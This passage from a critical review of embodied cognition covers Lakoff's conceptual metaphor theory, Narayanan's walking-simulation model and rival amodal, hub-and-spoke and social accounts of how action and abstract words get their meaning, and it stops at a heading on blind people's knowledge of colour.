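The dissertation's fully worked example is a newspaper headline about the Indian government "stumbling" as it implemented a plan to liberalise the economy. Narayanan first turned the headline into a short list: the topic (economic policy), the actor (the Indian government), the event (a stumble) and its status (in progress). The program then simulated a walk with a stumble in it and passed the result through the maps to the economic network. It concluded, among other things, that the plan had been suspended, and gave a value of 0.6, apparently a probability, for the plan's failure. The headline mentions neither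 suspension nor failure, and the program derived both from what happens to a walker who stumbles.

Gallese and Lakoff mention the sentence "France fell into a recession" in connection with the model. People who fall move from a higher place to a lower one, usually by accident, and if they fall into a hole, they may find it hard to get out. If France corresponds to the person and the recession to the hole, then France was not in a recession before, its economy has got worse, its government did not intend this, and recovery will take effort or help. In another phrase on their list, "Pulled out by Germany", Germany is a helper outside the hole.

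Jerome Feldman, who led the Berkeley research group with Lakoff, writes in *Computational Cognitive Linguistics* that the whole model has about 100 linked X-schemas and about 50 metaphor maps, taken from physical movement and health. He reported that it correctly interpreted all 30 of the short newspaper extracts used to develop it. It inferred whether people had met their goals, whether resources were running out and how far an event had progressed. Lakoff and Johnson concluded that motor schemas can "perform the appropriate abstract inferences about international economics" (quoted in *Lakoff and Johnson on Narayanan (1999)*, 2011).

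The 2011 reading of the dissertation is much less enthusiastic. It reports that Narayanan built the system around 20 sentences and tested it on nine more extracts, totalling 116 words, that he had chosen to resemble the first set. He translated every sentence into the program's format by hand, sometimes removing a difficult phrase. He also supplied facts that the program lacked, such as that the North American trade agreement NAFTA affects Mexico, and judged for himself whether the output was sensible. Some of the maps were very specific, including one from an incompetent doctor to a government. *Moving Right Along* (Narayanan, 1999) also describes the input as already parsed, so the program did not have to work out each sentence's grammar. *Language (Re)modelling* (2020) adds that the early systems in this tradition were not built to scale to mainstream uses.

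These limits matter little if the model was meant to show that the idea could work. It does show that a simulation of walking can lead to sensible conclusions about economic policy once somebody has supplied the right correspondences. But it can't show that human readers reach those conclusions this way, since they might simply know that "stumble" also means "run into difficulties". Narayanan also had to give the program a separate, non-metaphorical model of economics for the walking simulation to act on, so metaphor added conclusions to economic concepts that were already there.

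### Cogs: the motor system without the movement

Narayanan noticed that the phases of an X-schema match what linguists call aspect, the part of grammar that shows how far along an event is. "He is about to run", "he is running" and "he has run" describe different phases of the same action. Gallese and Lakoff proposed that the premotor cortex, which organises simple movements into complex actions, also supplies the meaning of aspect.

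They gave the example "he is doing something stupid". A listener doesn't know what the action is, and it may not even be physical, but can conclude that he has started it and not finished. On their account, the premotor cortex produces this inference by running through the phases of an action while its connections to primary motor cortex are inhibited. It therefore simulates the general structure of an action without any particular movement.

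Lakoff extended the idea to a class of concepts he called cogs. A cog is a structure in a secondary area of the brain, which has no direct connection to the muscles or sense organs. The structure is part of a specific action or perception when the secondary area is connected to primary areas, but it can serve as a general concept when those connections are inhibited. Gallese and Lakoff suggested that cogs provide the meanings of grammar and possibly all image schemas, which are simple, recurring patterns of bodily experience such as containment and movement along a path.

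Containment illustrates how such a pattern might support reasoning. Johnson notes that infants playing with nested cups and boxes learn that if a toy is in a cup and the cup is in a box, the toy is in the box. Lakoff argues that people can use the same structure for formal reasoning. If all spaniels are dogs and all dogs are animals, a person can conclude that all spaniels are animals by treating each category as a container inside the next.

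The proposal also has an unusual account of learning. The general structure of an unfinished event is already present in every action a child performs, so the child learns to inhibit the connections to the details rather than building a general concept from many particular ones.

Gallese and Lakoff admitted that the theory was vague, since it did not specify which brain areas compute which cogs. The match between grammatical aspect and motor control also has a simpler explanation. Storms and illnesses begin, continue and end, just as actions do. Any brain system that represents events would need to represent these phases, so finding them in both movement and grammar does not show that one system handles both.

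Cogs also narrow the gap between the two sides, because a concept that works while cut off from any particular sensation or movement looks a lot like the amodal concepts that Gallese and Lakoff rejected. They would answer that a cog is still part of the sensory-motor system and cannot be separated from the specific actions it helps to organise. But if the dispute is about location alone, the theory needs evidence from premotor cortex. A lack of activity in the hand area of primary motor cortex would not count against it, because cogs are supposed to work with that area disconnected.

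### The predictions of 2005

Metaphors based on specific actions lead to firmer predictions. Gallese and Lakoff expected brain imaging to show that "He grasped the idea" activates the regions involved in grasping, and "They kicked him out of class" those involved in kicking. They also expected that moving the hand or pushing would help people understand a metaphorical use of a verb such as "throw" or "bring" if the direction or force fit the verb's literal meaning, and hinder them if it didn't.

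They also predicted that if brain damage left a patient unable to grasp objects, recognise other people grasping them or even imagine grasping, the patient would have trouble conceiving of understanding as grasping. They doubted that such a patient would be found, for the same reason they didn't expect a small injury to remove the literal concept of grasping. They added that the usual tests for brain-damaged patients do not examine metaphor.

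Even if such a patient were found, they might well go on using the word "understand" normally after losing the grasping metaphor. By Lakoff's own analysis, people also conceive of understanding as seeing, following and digesting, and the patient would still have those three metaphors. A useful test would have to compare the metaphors. The theory implies that the patient should struggle to say what makes an idea slippery but have no trouble saying what makes one clear.

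In 2014, Lakoff warned about how to test the imaging prediction. Researchers had looked for activity in the foot area when people read "kick the bucket", and he thought they should expect "Not much". Many speakers don't picture kicking when they hear the phrase, and even for those who do, the kick is only indirectly connected to dying. Other idioms depend on a whole scene rather than the separate words. Someone who says "We're spinning our wheels in this relationship" may picture a car stuck in sand, and the journey metaphor applies to what they know about that car. Phrases with the same body part can also differ. "It's in your hands now" relies on a metaphor that treats control as control by the hands, but "an old hand" does not.

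Lakoff therefore advised researchers to ask volunteers what images they associate with each idiom. This is sensible if the researchers ask before seeing the results. Otherwise, a supporter of the theory could explain away any failure to find motor activity by saying that the volunteers had the wrong image in mind, or none.

### *The Neural Mind*

Lakoff and Narayanan restated the theory at book length in *The Neural Mind* (2025). They argue that thoughts take their structure from circuits we also use for seeing, touching and hearing. They repeat the claim about grammar in a section called "The Big Surprise: Aspect Is Motor Control".

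In the essay *The Mind's New Science*, the psychologist Howard Gardner (2025) summarises the book's claims that the brain contains thousands of metaphor circuits, that these work unconsciously, and that children acquire the simple ones through experience before they have language. Most of this was already in Lakoff's 2014 paper, but Gardner also describes the circuits as involving association areas, which connect sensorimotor circuits to "more abstract and subjective circuits for quantity, affection, and purpose".

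This is a considerable change from 2005, when Gallese and Lakoff doubted that the brain had any areas dedicated to linking other areas. If affection and purpose have their own circuits, metaphor only has to connect two things that the brain already represents, rather than create the abstract one out of the physical one. Opponents of strong embodiment could accept much of that.

Gardner admired the book's ambition but did not assess whether its claims were right. He wrote that he lacked the expertise to say which were well supported, which failed and which deserved the Scottish verdict of "Not Proven".

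### From talking in metaphors to thinking in them

Even a complete list of English metaphors would only show how people talk. Matthew McGlone, in *What Is the Explanatory Value of a Conceptual Metaphor?* (2007), objected that inferring thought from speech can become circular. If the evidence that people think of love as a journey is that they talk about it as one, then how they think cannot also explain how they talk.

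In 1993, Lakoff listed five kinds of evidence for conceptual metaphors: families of related word meanings, conclusions that people draw in both domains, people's understanding of new metaphors, regular changes in word meaning over the centuries, and psychological experiments. He concentrated on the first three, which he considered among the most robust. But the evidence on word meanings, new metaphors and historical change all comes from language, as do his examples of shared conclusions, such as "We're stuck". This evidence makes a good case that the metaphors form a system, since dozens of travel phrases are unlikely to fit love so neatly by chance. It doesn't show that the system is active in the mind of someone using one of the phrases. Lakoff has since cited gestures and behavioural experiments as well, which could provide evidence from outside language, if the experiments hold up.

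In *On Metaphoric Representation* (1996), the psychologist Gregory Murphy separated a strong version of the claim that metaphor shapes thought from a weak one. In the strong version, an abstract concept has no structure of its own, and people understand it only through the metaphor's source domain. In the weak version, the concept has its own structure, which metaphor has influenced.

The strong version has trouble explaining why people don't draw the wrong conclusions from the metaphors. If I hand you my cup, I no longer have it, but if I give you an idea, we both have it. A person who knew about ideas only by treating them as objects would have no way of knowing this. Several metaphors for one concept make the problem worse, because the person would need independent knowledge of ideas to tell when to treat them as objects and when as food.

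Lakoff's answers move toward the weak version. He and Gallese wrote that love has a minimal structure of its own (a lover, a beloved and a relationship) and that metaphors supply most but not all of the rest. In 2012, he noted that a mapping can leave out parts of the source domain. Narayanan's program, with its separate model of economics, also fits the weak version. These answers deal with the cup that changes hands, but they leave part of every abstract concept ungrounded by metaphor.

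Murphy also offered an alternative, that love and journeys are separate concepts with similar structures, and that people don't understand one through the other. Both can involve people with a common aim who meet obstacles, and speakers use this similarity when they talk about love. This explains "We're stuck" about as well as Lakoff's mapping does, but it works less well for primary metaphors. Affection has no obvious structure in common with temperature, nor does quantity with height, so Lakoff's explanation that people experience each pair together seems more natural.

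A simpler possibility, which Reilly and colleagues raised about "hammered", is that "grasp" just has a second meaning, which adults retrieve directly without thinking of hands. This has clearly happened with "comprehend", which most English speakers understand without knowing that it comes from a Latin verb for seizing.

Lakoff agrees that such words have a second meaning, but holds that the mapping gives them that meaning. He also accepts that the connection can disappear. "By and large" was once a sailing term for a ship that sailed well both close to the wind and with the wind behind it, but today's speakers know only that it means "mostly". The disagreement is therefore about whether "grasp" is still connected to the hand for today's speakers. Rucińska and Fondelli (2022), in *Enacting Metaphors in Systemic Collaborative Therapy*, describe a view on which some metaphors produce a response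 in the brain's motor areas or elsewhere, while others are understandable simply because they have become part of the language.

New metaphors give Lakoff some support. A listener hearing for the first time that a proof has "butter on it" could probably work out that the proof is hard to grasp, but would need the link between ideas and objects to do so. This shows only that people can use the link when a phrase is unfamiliar. They may not use it when they hear an ordinary sentence such as "John grasps the concept".

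The philosopher Nikola Kompa has raised a problem that would remain even if the hand area responded every time. Simulating a literal grasp is not enough to understand what it is to grasp an idea. The simulation represents fingers closing around an object, but not being able to explain a theorem or use it to solve a new problem. To get from one to the other, the listener needs some concept of understanding and has to know what in it corresponds to the fingers and the object.

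Lakoff's mapping circuits are meant to supply the correspondences, and primary metaphors offer a partial answer to the rest. A child feels both affection and warmth, so she has experience of both things being linked. A baby who learns about a toy by holding it might likewise experience grasping and understanding together. But then the child's concept of affection rests partly on feeling it, and the concept of understanding partly on the experience of something starting to make sense. The simulated grasp could still add useful conclusions, such as that a firm grasp is hard to lose, without being the main source of the word's meaning. "Recession" and "justice" are further from any single experience a child could have while holding something, so even this partial answer depends on a long chain of other concepts in their case.

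## Rival accounts: concepts outside the motor system, or in several formats

Metaphor can ground "grasping an idea" in hand movements only if the literal word "grasp" gets some of its meaning from the motor system. Critics of strong embodiment doubt that it does, or think the motor system contributes little. Some argue that the concept of grasping a cup is amodal, and that activity in the hand area is a side effect of thinking about it. Pluralists argue that the brain stores the concept in several formats, and that motor information is only one part of it.

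### Motor activity as a side effect

The neuroscientist Bradford Mahon and the psychologist Alfonso Caramazza set out the first position in 2008. On their account, someone who reads "grasp" retrieves an amodal concept, and that is enough to understand the word. Activity then spreads from the concept to the motor system, because the two are connected. Similarly, people reach for their pockets when a phone rings, but they don't need to reach to recognise the ringtone.

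Brain images would look much the same on this account as on the simulation account. The brain needs connections between the concept of grasping and the hand area anyway, since people can pick up a cup when asked. If activity flows along such connections whenever a concept is active, it will follow the body map, as it would in simulation. Caramazza and colleagues (2014) note that researchers disagree about whether the findings support embodiment or are equally consistent with the older theories.

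Mahon and Caramazza proposed that motor information enriches a concept without constituting it. A carpenter who remembers the weight of a hammer may have a richer thought on hearing "hammer" than someone who has only seen one in a shop, but both understand the word. This also gives amodal theorists an answer to the grounding problem, because a concept outside the perceptual and motor systems can still be connected to them.

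How the connections work is still largely unexplained. Mahon (2015) wrote that the field needs a theory of how amodal concepts and the sensorimotor system exchange information, not a new theory of concepts. Without such a theory, the account doesn't specify when activity should spread or how far, so it is compatible with almost any brain-imaging result.

The account also separates two claims that Lakoff combines: that people think of understanding as a kind of grasping, with ideas in the place of objects, and that they use the brain's hand area to do so. If the concepts of grasping and understanding are both amodal, the first claim of conceptual metaphor theory could be true even though the second is false.

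### The reply from timing

Simulation theorists reply that some motor activity starts too early to be a side effect. Casasanto describes MEG studies that detected it within tens of milliseconds of the brain identifying a spoken word. If people first had to retrieve an amodal concept, there would seem to be little time for activity to spread to the motor system.

This reply assumes that the brain finishes retrieving the concept before activity spreads to other systems. An amodal theorist can say that activity starts to spread during retrieval, so motor activity could begin almost as early as the concept does. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that motor activity comes before the amodal concept, but they have no agreed way to detect when an amodal concept becomes active.

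The range of timings complicates the case for both sides. According to the review *Dynamics of language grounding*, effects of this kind start anywhere from just over 100 milliseconds to more than 800. The latest could easily come from people picturing an action after they have understood the sentence, but the earliest are harder to explain as a side effect.

### Machery's objection to the experiments

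In *Neo-Empiricism*, the philosopher Machery made three criticisms of the experiments behind theories such as Barsalou's. The piece summarises a critique he published in 2007.

Machery's first point was that neither amodal theories nor simulation theories in general make specific predictions. Only a model that states both the format of a concept and the processes that use it can do that. In the "branch" and "root" experiment, for example, an amodal model predicts the result only if it includes the right stored fact. Machery thought that some amodal theories, combined with suitable processes, predicted most of Barsalou's findings.

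The criticism applies to both sides, because a theorist who adds the right process after seeing the results has explained them without predicting them. The psychologist Allan Paivio also objected, in a comment under Machery's piece, that by 1983 he had listed over 60 findings that fitted his own theory of separate verbal and non-verbal codes but not theories with a single amodal code. Machery could still ask which single-code model Paivio had ruled out.

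Second, Machery argued that experimenters too often chose tasks that people might solve best with perceptual memories. Someone asked whether a cat's ears are pointed may well picture a cat, whatever the format of their concepts. Finally, he warned against generalising from one process or subject area to others, since people might use perceptual representations for some purposes and amodal ones for the rest.

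### What "amodal" means, and the case of number

These arguments are harder to settle because the two sides have no agreed test for whether a concept is amodal. In *What we mean when we say semantic* (Reilly, Shain and colleagues, 2024), 52 researchers, including Mahon, Hickok and several pluralists, tried to agree on definitions of 17 terms. They wrote that many of them had struggled to understand what others meant by calling a concept amodal. The philosopher Renato Raia points out that researchers also disagree about what a concept is.

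*The amodal brain and the offloading hypothesis* (Machery, 2016) examines two proposed criteria for distinguishing perceptual representations from amodal ones. Barsalou had suggested that perceptual representations are analogue, meaning that they vary with what they represent, as the mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature. But the brain's system for estimating numbers is also analogue, and researchers usually consider it amodal. The philosopher Jesse Prinz had defined perceptual representations as those that occur in perceptual systems. This definition doesn't solve the problem, because researchers disagree about where in the brain those systems end.

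Machery thought researchers could make progress without a definition by looking for several kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion. One test is whether switching between senses makes thinking harder. If thinking about a sound uses auditory cortex, thinking about a motorbike's noise should be easier after thinking about a cow's than after thinking about a fire engine's colour. If it is no easier, the concept is probably amodal.

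Machery's best example is number. People's estimates become less precise as the number grows, and they do so at the same rate for objects they see and sounds they hear. People can add a set of objects to a sequence of sounds about as well as they can add two sets of objects, even though the first task requires switching between senses. Two-day-old babies who have got used to sequences of four sounds prefer to look at four objects rather than twelve. Machery concluded that a single amodal system estimates numbers from both sight and sound.

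A simulation theorist could call this system perceptual but shared between the senses. Machery replied that the theory would then lose its claim to simplicity, and that nobody had explained how to tell such a system from an amodal one. He seems right that some concepts of number aren't tied to one sense. But he also argued, from number and other examples, that perhaps all concepts are amodal. This is the sort of generalisation he had warned against, and how people estimate the number of dots on a screen is weak evidence about the meaning of "grasp".

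Barsalou complained in 1999 that theorists had little evidence for amodal symbols, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that some researchers still say so. In *Causal Knowledge in Semantic Networks*, the neuroscientist Bedny (2025) gave a more specific account of amodal knowledge, describing it as a store of "intuitive theories" about causes, such as what makes living things ill, which people can acquire equally well from language and from sight. Her evidence from blind people is a good argument that knowledge of animals doesn't depend on having seen them. But it is less relevant to action words, because blind people also have motor experience of actions such as grasping a cup.

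### Offloading

Amodal theorists have to explain why perception and movement affect so many tasks. Machery doubted that they could dismiss every such result as a side effect. He proposed that people often offload work onto their perceptual and motor systems. In his view, people's concepts are amodal, but they use perceptual and motor memories to solve problems when the concept lacks the necessary detail, or when doing so is quicker. In arithmetic, for example, people use simple visual cues in the way an equation is written to work out which parts belong together.

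On Mahon and Caramazza's account, disturbing the hand area should leave the understanding of "grasp" unchanged, whereas Machery's offloading hypothesis implies that it could affect any task that people solve by consulting motor memories. Evidence that the motor system has a causal role would therefore not refute every amodal theory. Machery left open when people offload and whether they do it deliberately, so the hypothesis doesn't yet predict which tasks should be affected.

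### A hub and its spokes

The best-known pluralist theory is the hub-and-spoke model of Karalyn Patterson, Matthew Lambon Ralph and their colleagues. The spokes are modality-specific areas, which store what a cat looks like, how it sounds and how to stroke it. The hub, in the front part of both temporal lobes, connects these features and represents what they have in common.

The brain needs a hub because similar things don't always look, sound or feel alike. A whale looks more like a shark than a bat, but whales and bats are both mammals. Sorting animals by appearance or sound alone would therefore group some of them wrongly. A system that combines all the features can learn which combinations matter and which members of a category are unusual.

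The main evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys tissue in and around this part of the brain. Patients lose different kinds of knowledge about a thing together. Someone who no longer knows what a dog looks like, for example, usually doesn't know what it sounds like or what it does either. Machery argued that if knowledge were spread over the sensory and motor areas, as simulation theories claim, damage in one place should instead remove one kind of feature from all concepts. Patients would forget what dogs, apples and hammers look like, but still know how they sound and smell.

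This is a strong objection to a theory with no hub, such as Gallese and Lakoff's from 2005. It is much weaker against Barsalou's theory, which includes convergence zones. If the damaged area holds the instructions for bringing back the look, sound and feel of a dog, its loss would stop the word "dog" from bringing back any of them, even if the sensory areas were healthy. The disease shows that a shared area is necessary for understanding, but not whether it is sufficient.

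The hub-and-spoke model also predicts that damage to a single spoke should weaken one kind of knowledge across many concepts. Damage to the motor areas for the hand should therefore affect "hammer" more than "cloud", whereas Mahon and Caramazza's account predicts that the meaning of both words should survive.

### The difference between a slap and a jab

The linguist Kemmerer (2015), in *Are the motor features of verb meanings represented in the precentral motor cortices?*, applied a similar theory to verbs. He answered the question in his title with a qualified yes, referring to primary motor and premotor cortex. His theory has three sources of knowledge:

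- Modality-specific areas store the patterns that recur in similar experiences, such as the movements involved in slapping.
- Hubs connect the senses, sort things into categories and help to decide which specific features to re-activate.
- Memories of which words tend to occur together provide some knowledge without any simulation.

Kemmerer thought the motor features mattered most for telling similar verbs apart. English has more than 100 verbs for ways of moving from place to place, and people who know them can judge that "strut" is closer to "sashay" than to "stroll". They can also judge that "slap" is closer to "spank" than to "jab". Other languages make further distinctions, such as the verb *widawid* in Ilocano, a language of the Philippines, which means swinging the arms while walking. A hub could record that all these are ways of moving, but Kemmerer argued that the fine differences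 depend on the brain areas specific to movement and sight.

Readers don't always need such detail. Kemmerer gave the example of a short story whose narrator remembers being "pummeled as a teenager". A reader could recall both how pummelling looks and how it feels to do it, or only how it looks. The hubs, or the words that usually appear with "pummel", might be enough for a shallower understanding. Readers could even judge that "pummel" is more like "punch" than "prod" just from how the movements look.

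Critics of embodiment often argue that motor activity can't be part of a word's meaning if it comes and goes with the task. Kemmerer replied with a comparison to colour words. People are slower to name the ink colour when the word "green" appears in red, and psychologists usually explain this by saying that readers can't help retrieving the word's meaning. The effect shrinks or disappears under some conditions, for instance when only one letter is coloured, but nobody concludes from this that "green" doesn't mean a colour. By the same reasoning, motor activity that varies with the task could still be part of a word's meaning.

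The comparison shows that a feature can belong to a meaning without being active every time, but not what format the feature has. An amodal theorist could agree that "green" means a colour and that people sometimes fail to retrieve it, and still deny that the knowledge is in visual cortex.

Kemmerer also said it would count against his theory if disrupting or enhancing activity in the motor areas didn't change people's performance on a task that requires a verb's motor features. He acknowledged that such tasks are hard to design. They would have to involve differences that people can't judge by sight, such as the difference between holding a ball and squeezing it hard, which can look the same. As with tests of weak embodiment, the experimenters would also need to choose the task in advance.

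His theory suggests that understanding a metaphor such as "John grasps the concept" should depend only modestly on the hand area. Kemmerer quoted Jeffrey Binder and Rutvik Desai, who hold that schematic knowledge is enough in familiar contexts and that sensory and motor systems contribute more in new ones. This metaphor is familiar, and understanding it doesn't require people to distinguish a grasp from a pinch.

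### Dove's several formats

The philosopher Dove (2011), in *On the need for embodied and dis-embodied cognition*, argued that people represent concepts in at least two ways: by simulating their dealings with objects and events, and through language. Language matters most for abstract words. But *A test of the symbol interdependency hypothesis with both concrete and abstract stimuli* explains that, on this view, a single word can activate both kinds of representation. "Cat" might bring back the feel of fur along with the words that usually go with "cat".

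On this theory, damage to the sensory or motor areas should impair the first kind of knowledge but leave the second intact. Someone could lose the feel of a grasp and still know from language that people grasp things with their hands. Damage to language areas should impair understanding more for words whose meaning relies on the second kind.

Machery objected that positing both an amodal and a perceptual concept of a cat is wasteful and doesn't explain why ordinary tasks use both. His own proposal, offloading, isn't obviously more economical, because it requires the brain to store perceptual memories of cats as well as an amodal concept. The two theories therefore posit nearly the same stored information. They differ over whether the perceptual memories are part of the concept or a resource that people consult when the concept isn't enough.

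### What the positions predict

The table compares the positions for an action word such as "grasp".

| Position | Activity in motor areas | Timing | Stimulating or disrupting motor areas | Brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong simulation | Whenever someone understands the word | Before understanding is complete | Changes understanding in every task, if it affects enough of the network for grasping | Losing the whole network removes the meaning |
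| Weak simulation | When the context calls for details of the action | Early, in those contexts | Changes speed or accuracy when the details matter | Motor damage removes detail but leaves general understanding |
| Amodal | Often, as a side effect or through offloading | After the concept starts to become active, which may be early | Leaves understanding intact, but may affect tasks that people offload | Motor damage spares the concept; damage to the amodal store removes it |
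| Pluralism | Varies with task, context and familiarity | Early or late, depending on the same factors | Changes performance when a task needs motor features | Motor damage blurs fine distinctions; hub damage affects every kind of feature |

Brain images are a poor way to choose between these positions because all four allow for activity in the hand area. The absence of activity is more informative, since strong simulation is wrong if people clearly understand "grasp" while the motor areas and the rest of the network are inactive. Stimulation and damage separate strong simulation from the amodal view better, but a small effect on a task that requires motor detail would fit every position except the simplest amodal account, which has no offloading.

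### Whether weak embodiment and pluralism still differ

Weak embodiment and pluralism make almost the same predictions in the table. They differ mainly in how much they cover. Weak embodiment is a claim only about simulation and doesn't specify where the rest of the meaning comes from. Pluralists attribute the rest to hubs, language or amodal codes. Someone can therefore hold both views, and Kemmerer in effect does.

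Amodal and embodied accounts have also moved closer together. The *Open Encyclopedia* describes a common compromise, which it attributes to Mahon, in which amodal symbols have the central role and simulation a peripheral one. *Dynamics of language grounding* calls the debate between the extreme positions "sterile", because the evidence doesn't show that sensory and motor systems are sufficient for meaning or that they are superfluous. The remaining disagreement is partly about terminology. Two researchers may agree that losing motor information would make someone worse at telling "slap" from "jab", and disagree only about whether to count that ability as part of understanding "slap".

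What the hubs contain is still a factual question. They might hold compressed traces of what people have seen, heard and done, as weak embodiment predicts, or they might hold knowledge in a format that doesn't derive from the senses. One way to find out is to compare people with very different experience. If the hub represents "glitter" in the same way in people blind from birth and people who can see, it can't hold mainly compressed visual memories. For "grasp", the equivalent comparison would be between people born with and without hands.

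## Other accounts of how abstract words get their meaning

Theories of amodal symbols, hubs and spokes concern where the brain stores a concept and in what format. They don't explain what a concept such as justice contains or how a child acquires it. Lakoff explained both largely through metaphor. Other researchers think most of the content comes from whole situations, from feelings or from other people's words. Some who also give metaphor a large role think it gradually frees words from bodily experience, which is almost the reverse of Lakoff's view.

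### Simulated situations

In 1999, Barsalou used one of Lakoff and Johnson's examples, anger as liquid exploding from a container, to criticise metaphor as an explanation of abstract concepts. He argued that someone who knew only this about anger would hardly understand it. As with Kompa's point about grasping, the listener must already know something about anger to connect the liquid to it. Barsalou thought that people gain this knowledge directly, and that metaphor then elaborates on it. They notice that something has blocked a goal, feel the emotion, and often react, for instance by taking revenge.

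He also suspected that "explode", like "hammered", may simply have a second meaning, so that "John exploded in anger" brings angry behaviour to mind without any thought of liquids.

Barsalou's account of abstract concepts starts with a simulated sequence of events. Attention then picks out the relevant part, which usually includes the person's own mental states. He thought these states were essential to abstract concepts, which nobody could build from perceptions of the outside world alone.

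Barsalou worked through the example of truth. Suppose somebody hears that there is a balloon above a cloud outside and simulates the scene. They then look out of the window, and if what they see matches the simulation, they might say "It's true". After many such comparisons, they have a simulator for truth, which reproduces the experience of finding that a simulation fits the world. A failed match gives the concept of falsity. Anger involves a similar mismatch, between how a person wants things to be and how they are, together with the emotion and the urge to act. Barsalou noted that babies constantly have expectations about food and comfort that turn out right or wrong, so they would have the experiences that underlie "true" and "false" long before they learn the words.

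He described only one everyday sense of each word, and admitted that people might not represent truth this way even if they could. In *Situating Abstract Concepts*, Barsalou and Wiemer-Hastings (2004) sought evidence by asking volunteers to list typical properties of three abstract concepts (truth, freedom and invention), three concrete ones (bird, car and sofa) and three in between, such as farming. The volunteers described situations for all nine, mentioning people, settings, events and mental states. They said more about objects and places for the concrete concepts, and more about beliefs, communication and social institutions for the abstract ones.

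This supports Barsalou's view of what abstract concepts contain but provides little evidence about their format, since a person listing facts about freedom might be drawing on simulations, amodal knowledge or remembered sentences. Barsalou and Wiemer-Hastings claimed only that simulations could represent this content in principle, and called the study exploratory.

Justice is a harder test than truth. *Grounded understanding of abstract concepts* gives the example of a reader who meets the word in a context such as the police catching a criminal. Barsalou can partly answer Casasanto's objection about replaying a trial, because a replay of sights and sounds contains no mental states and doesn't single out any part of the scene. On his approach, the courtroom would be only the background, and the concept itself might be the experience of comparing what someone gets with what they deserve.

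But this comparison is difficult to describe without using the concept of justice. A burglar who expects to escape but gets caught also finds that the world doesn't match a simulation, yet the arrest isn't unjust. The mismatch has to be with what ought to happen, and knowing that is a large part of understanding the word. A supporter of Barsalou could reply that this knowledge grows out of simpler experiences, such as a child's protest when a sibling gets the bigger slice of cake. That may be right, but the supporter would still have to explain how the child gets from wanting more cake to judging that the division is unfair.

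There is also little evidence from the brain. Casasanto notes that the most direct imaging test of simulated situations, a 2008 study by Kyle Simmons, Barsalou and colleagues, did not report clear activity in modality-specific areas corresponding to building up a situation, even for concrete concepts.

### Emotion and sensations inside the body

The psychologist Gabriella Vigliocco and her colleagues proposed that emotion connects abstract words to experience, much as sight and touch connect concrete words to it.

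Their best-known evidence concerns how quickly people recognise words. People usually recognise concrete words faster than abstract ones, and psychologists had two main explanations for this. One was that concrete words come with a mental image as well as a verbal code, and the other was that it is easier to think of a context for them. In *The representation of abstract words*, Kousta, Vigliocco and colleagues (2011) argued that neither could account for the experimental findings. When they controlled for imageability, ease of finding a context, familiarity and the age at which people learn a word, people recognised the abstract words faster. Kousta and colleagues attributed this to emotion, because abstract words tend to be more emotional than concrete ones, and emotional words are easier to recognise.

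In a later experiment, Michael Moffat and colleagues found that words associated with more emotional experience were easier to categorise if they were abstract and harder if they were concrete. This suggests that emotion is more useful for abstract words, rather than just making any word more noticeable.

A faster response to a word doesn't show that emotion gives the word its meaning. "Justice" may bring back anger at a wrongful conviction or relief when the prisoner goes free, but a traffic jam or a lost key can also cause anger, so the feeling doesn't distinguish injustice from bad luck. Words such as "multiplication" have no clear feeling attached to them. Winter (2022), in *Abstract concepts and emotion*, also argues against the emotional account, using evidence from several languages.

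Brain imaging may not show whether understanding abstract words involves simulating emotions. Casasanto points out that the areas that produce emotions, such as the amygdala, have many other functions, so activity there doesn't meet his standard for a test of simulation.

The psychologists Louise Connell and Dermot Lynott broadened the proposal to include interoception, the sensing of what is happening inside the body, such as a racing heart or an empty stomach. Most researchers had asked only about the five traditional senses. Volunteers rated how strongly they experienced the meanings of more than 32,000 words through these senses and through interoception. Interoception was much more important for abstract words than for concrete ones.

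Such ratings, called sensorimotor norms, cover far more vocabulary than any laboratory experiment. Some abstract words also look more connected with the body in these norms than in ratings of the five senses alone. But the norms record what people report when asked to think about a word's connection with the body. A person might give "injustice" a high rating because they remember feeling sick at a verdict, yet understand the word in a newspaper without any change in their stomach or in the brain areas that monitor it.

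### Words as social tools

Children learn about justice from situations and feelings, but also from adults who tell them what is fair and argue with them about it. The psychologist Anna Borghi and her colleagues made learning from other people central to their theory, "words as social tools".

*Sociality to Reach Objects and to Catch Meaning* explains why other people should matter more for abstract words than for concrete ones. Animals have clear boundaries and look somewhat alike, so a child can form a category of things that move by themselves before learning the word "animal", which then makes the category tidier. Events that people call "just" don't resemble each other in this way, and a child would probably never group them without hearing people use the same word for all of them. Having the word also lets the child ask about it. On this theory, adults rely more on language and on their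 experience of learning from others when they think about justice than when they think about cats.

One theory predicts that abstract words should engage the mouth, because people learned them through conversation or because they silently explain the words to themselves. In *Grounding Abstractness*, volunteers matched words to definitions and responded with either the hand or the mouth. Hand responses were faster overall, but the difference was smaller for abstract words. This fits the theory, although people may simply be more likely to repeat difficult words under their breath.

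Studies of the brain's language areas provide better evidence. *Three symbol ungrounding problems* (Dove, 2015) reviews reports of patients who have more trouble with abstract words than with concrete ones after damage to the left hemisphere, which handles most language processing. Some patients with semantic dementia have more trouble with concrete words. When Costanza Papagno and colleagues used TMS to disturb two areas of the left hemisphere in healthy volunteers, the volunteers became less accurate at recognising abstract words. Disturbing an area on the right affected concrete words instead. However, the volunteers only had to decide whether each string of letters was a word, which people can often do without thinking much about its meaning.

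The main difficulty for the theory is Harnad's dictionary problem. If other words explain "justice", something has to explain those words. *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition* makes the related objection that nobody has made clear how word forms represent the meaning of an abstract concept, and adds that this is a problem for every account. Saying that an amodal symbol represents justice because the senses can't leaves the content of the concept unexplained.

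Borghi's theory can partly avoid this objection because it keeps simulation for concrete words and gives it some role in abstract ones. Her supporters might also say that language is itself a bodily experience, since we hear and speak it. But Lenci and colleagues (2018) do not think this is enough to make abstract concepts embodied. If the sound of "justice" counted as grounding, saying any word aloud would ground it.

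Dove argues that researchers have treated three different problems as one. The first is generalisation, which the hub is meant to perform for categories such as "mammal". The second is flexibility, since a word may involve the senses in one sentence and not in another. The third, which he calls disembodiment, is that concepts such as justice and odd numbers seem to have no sensory content.

Dove thinks language helps with the third problem, disembodiment, because words can stand for things that nobody can perceive. It may also help with the second, by allowing people to understand conventional metaphors without re-activating their literal meaning. He is less sure that it helps with the first, generalisation, because people seem able to generalise without labels. He finds metaphor promising for some cases of disembodiment but not for generalisation, which people manage in plain, non-metaphorical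 contexts. A theory might therefore explain the meaning of "justice" without helping to explain that of "mammal".

### What people born blind know about colour

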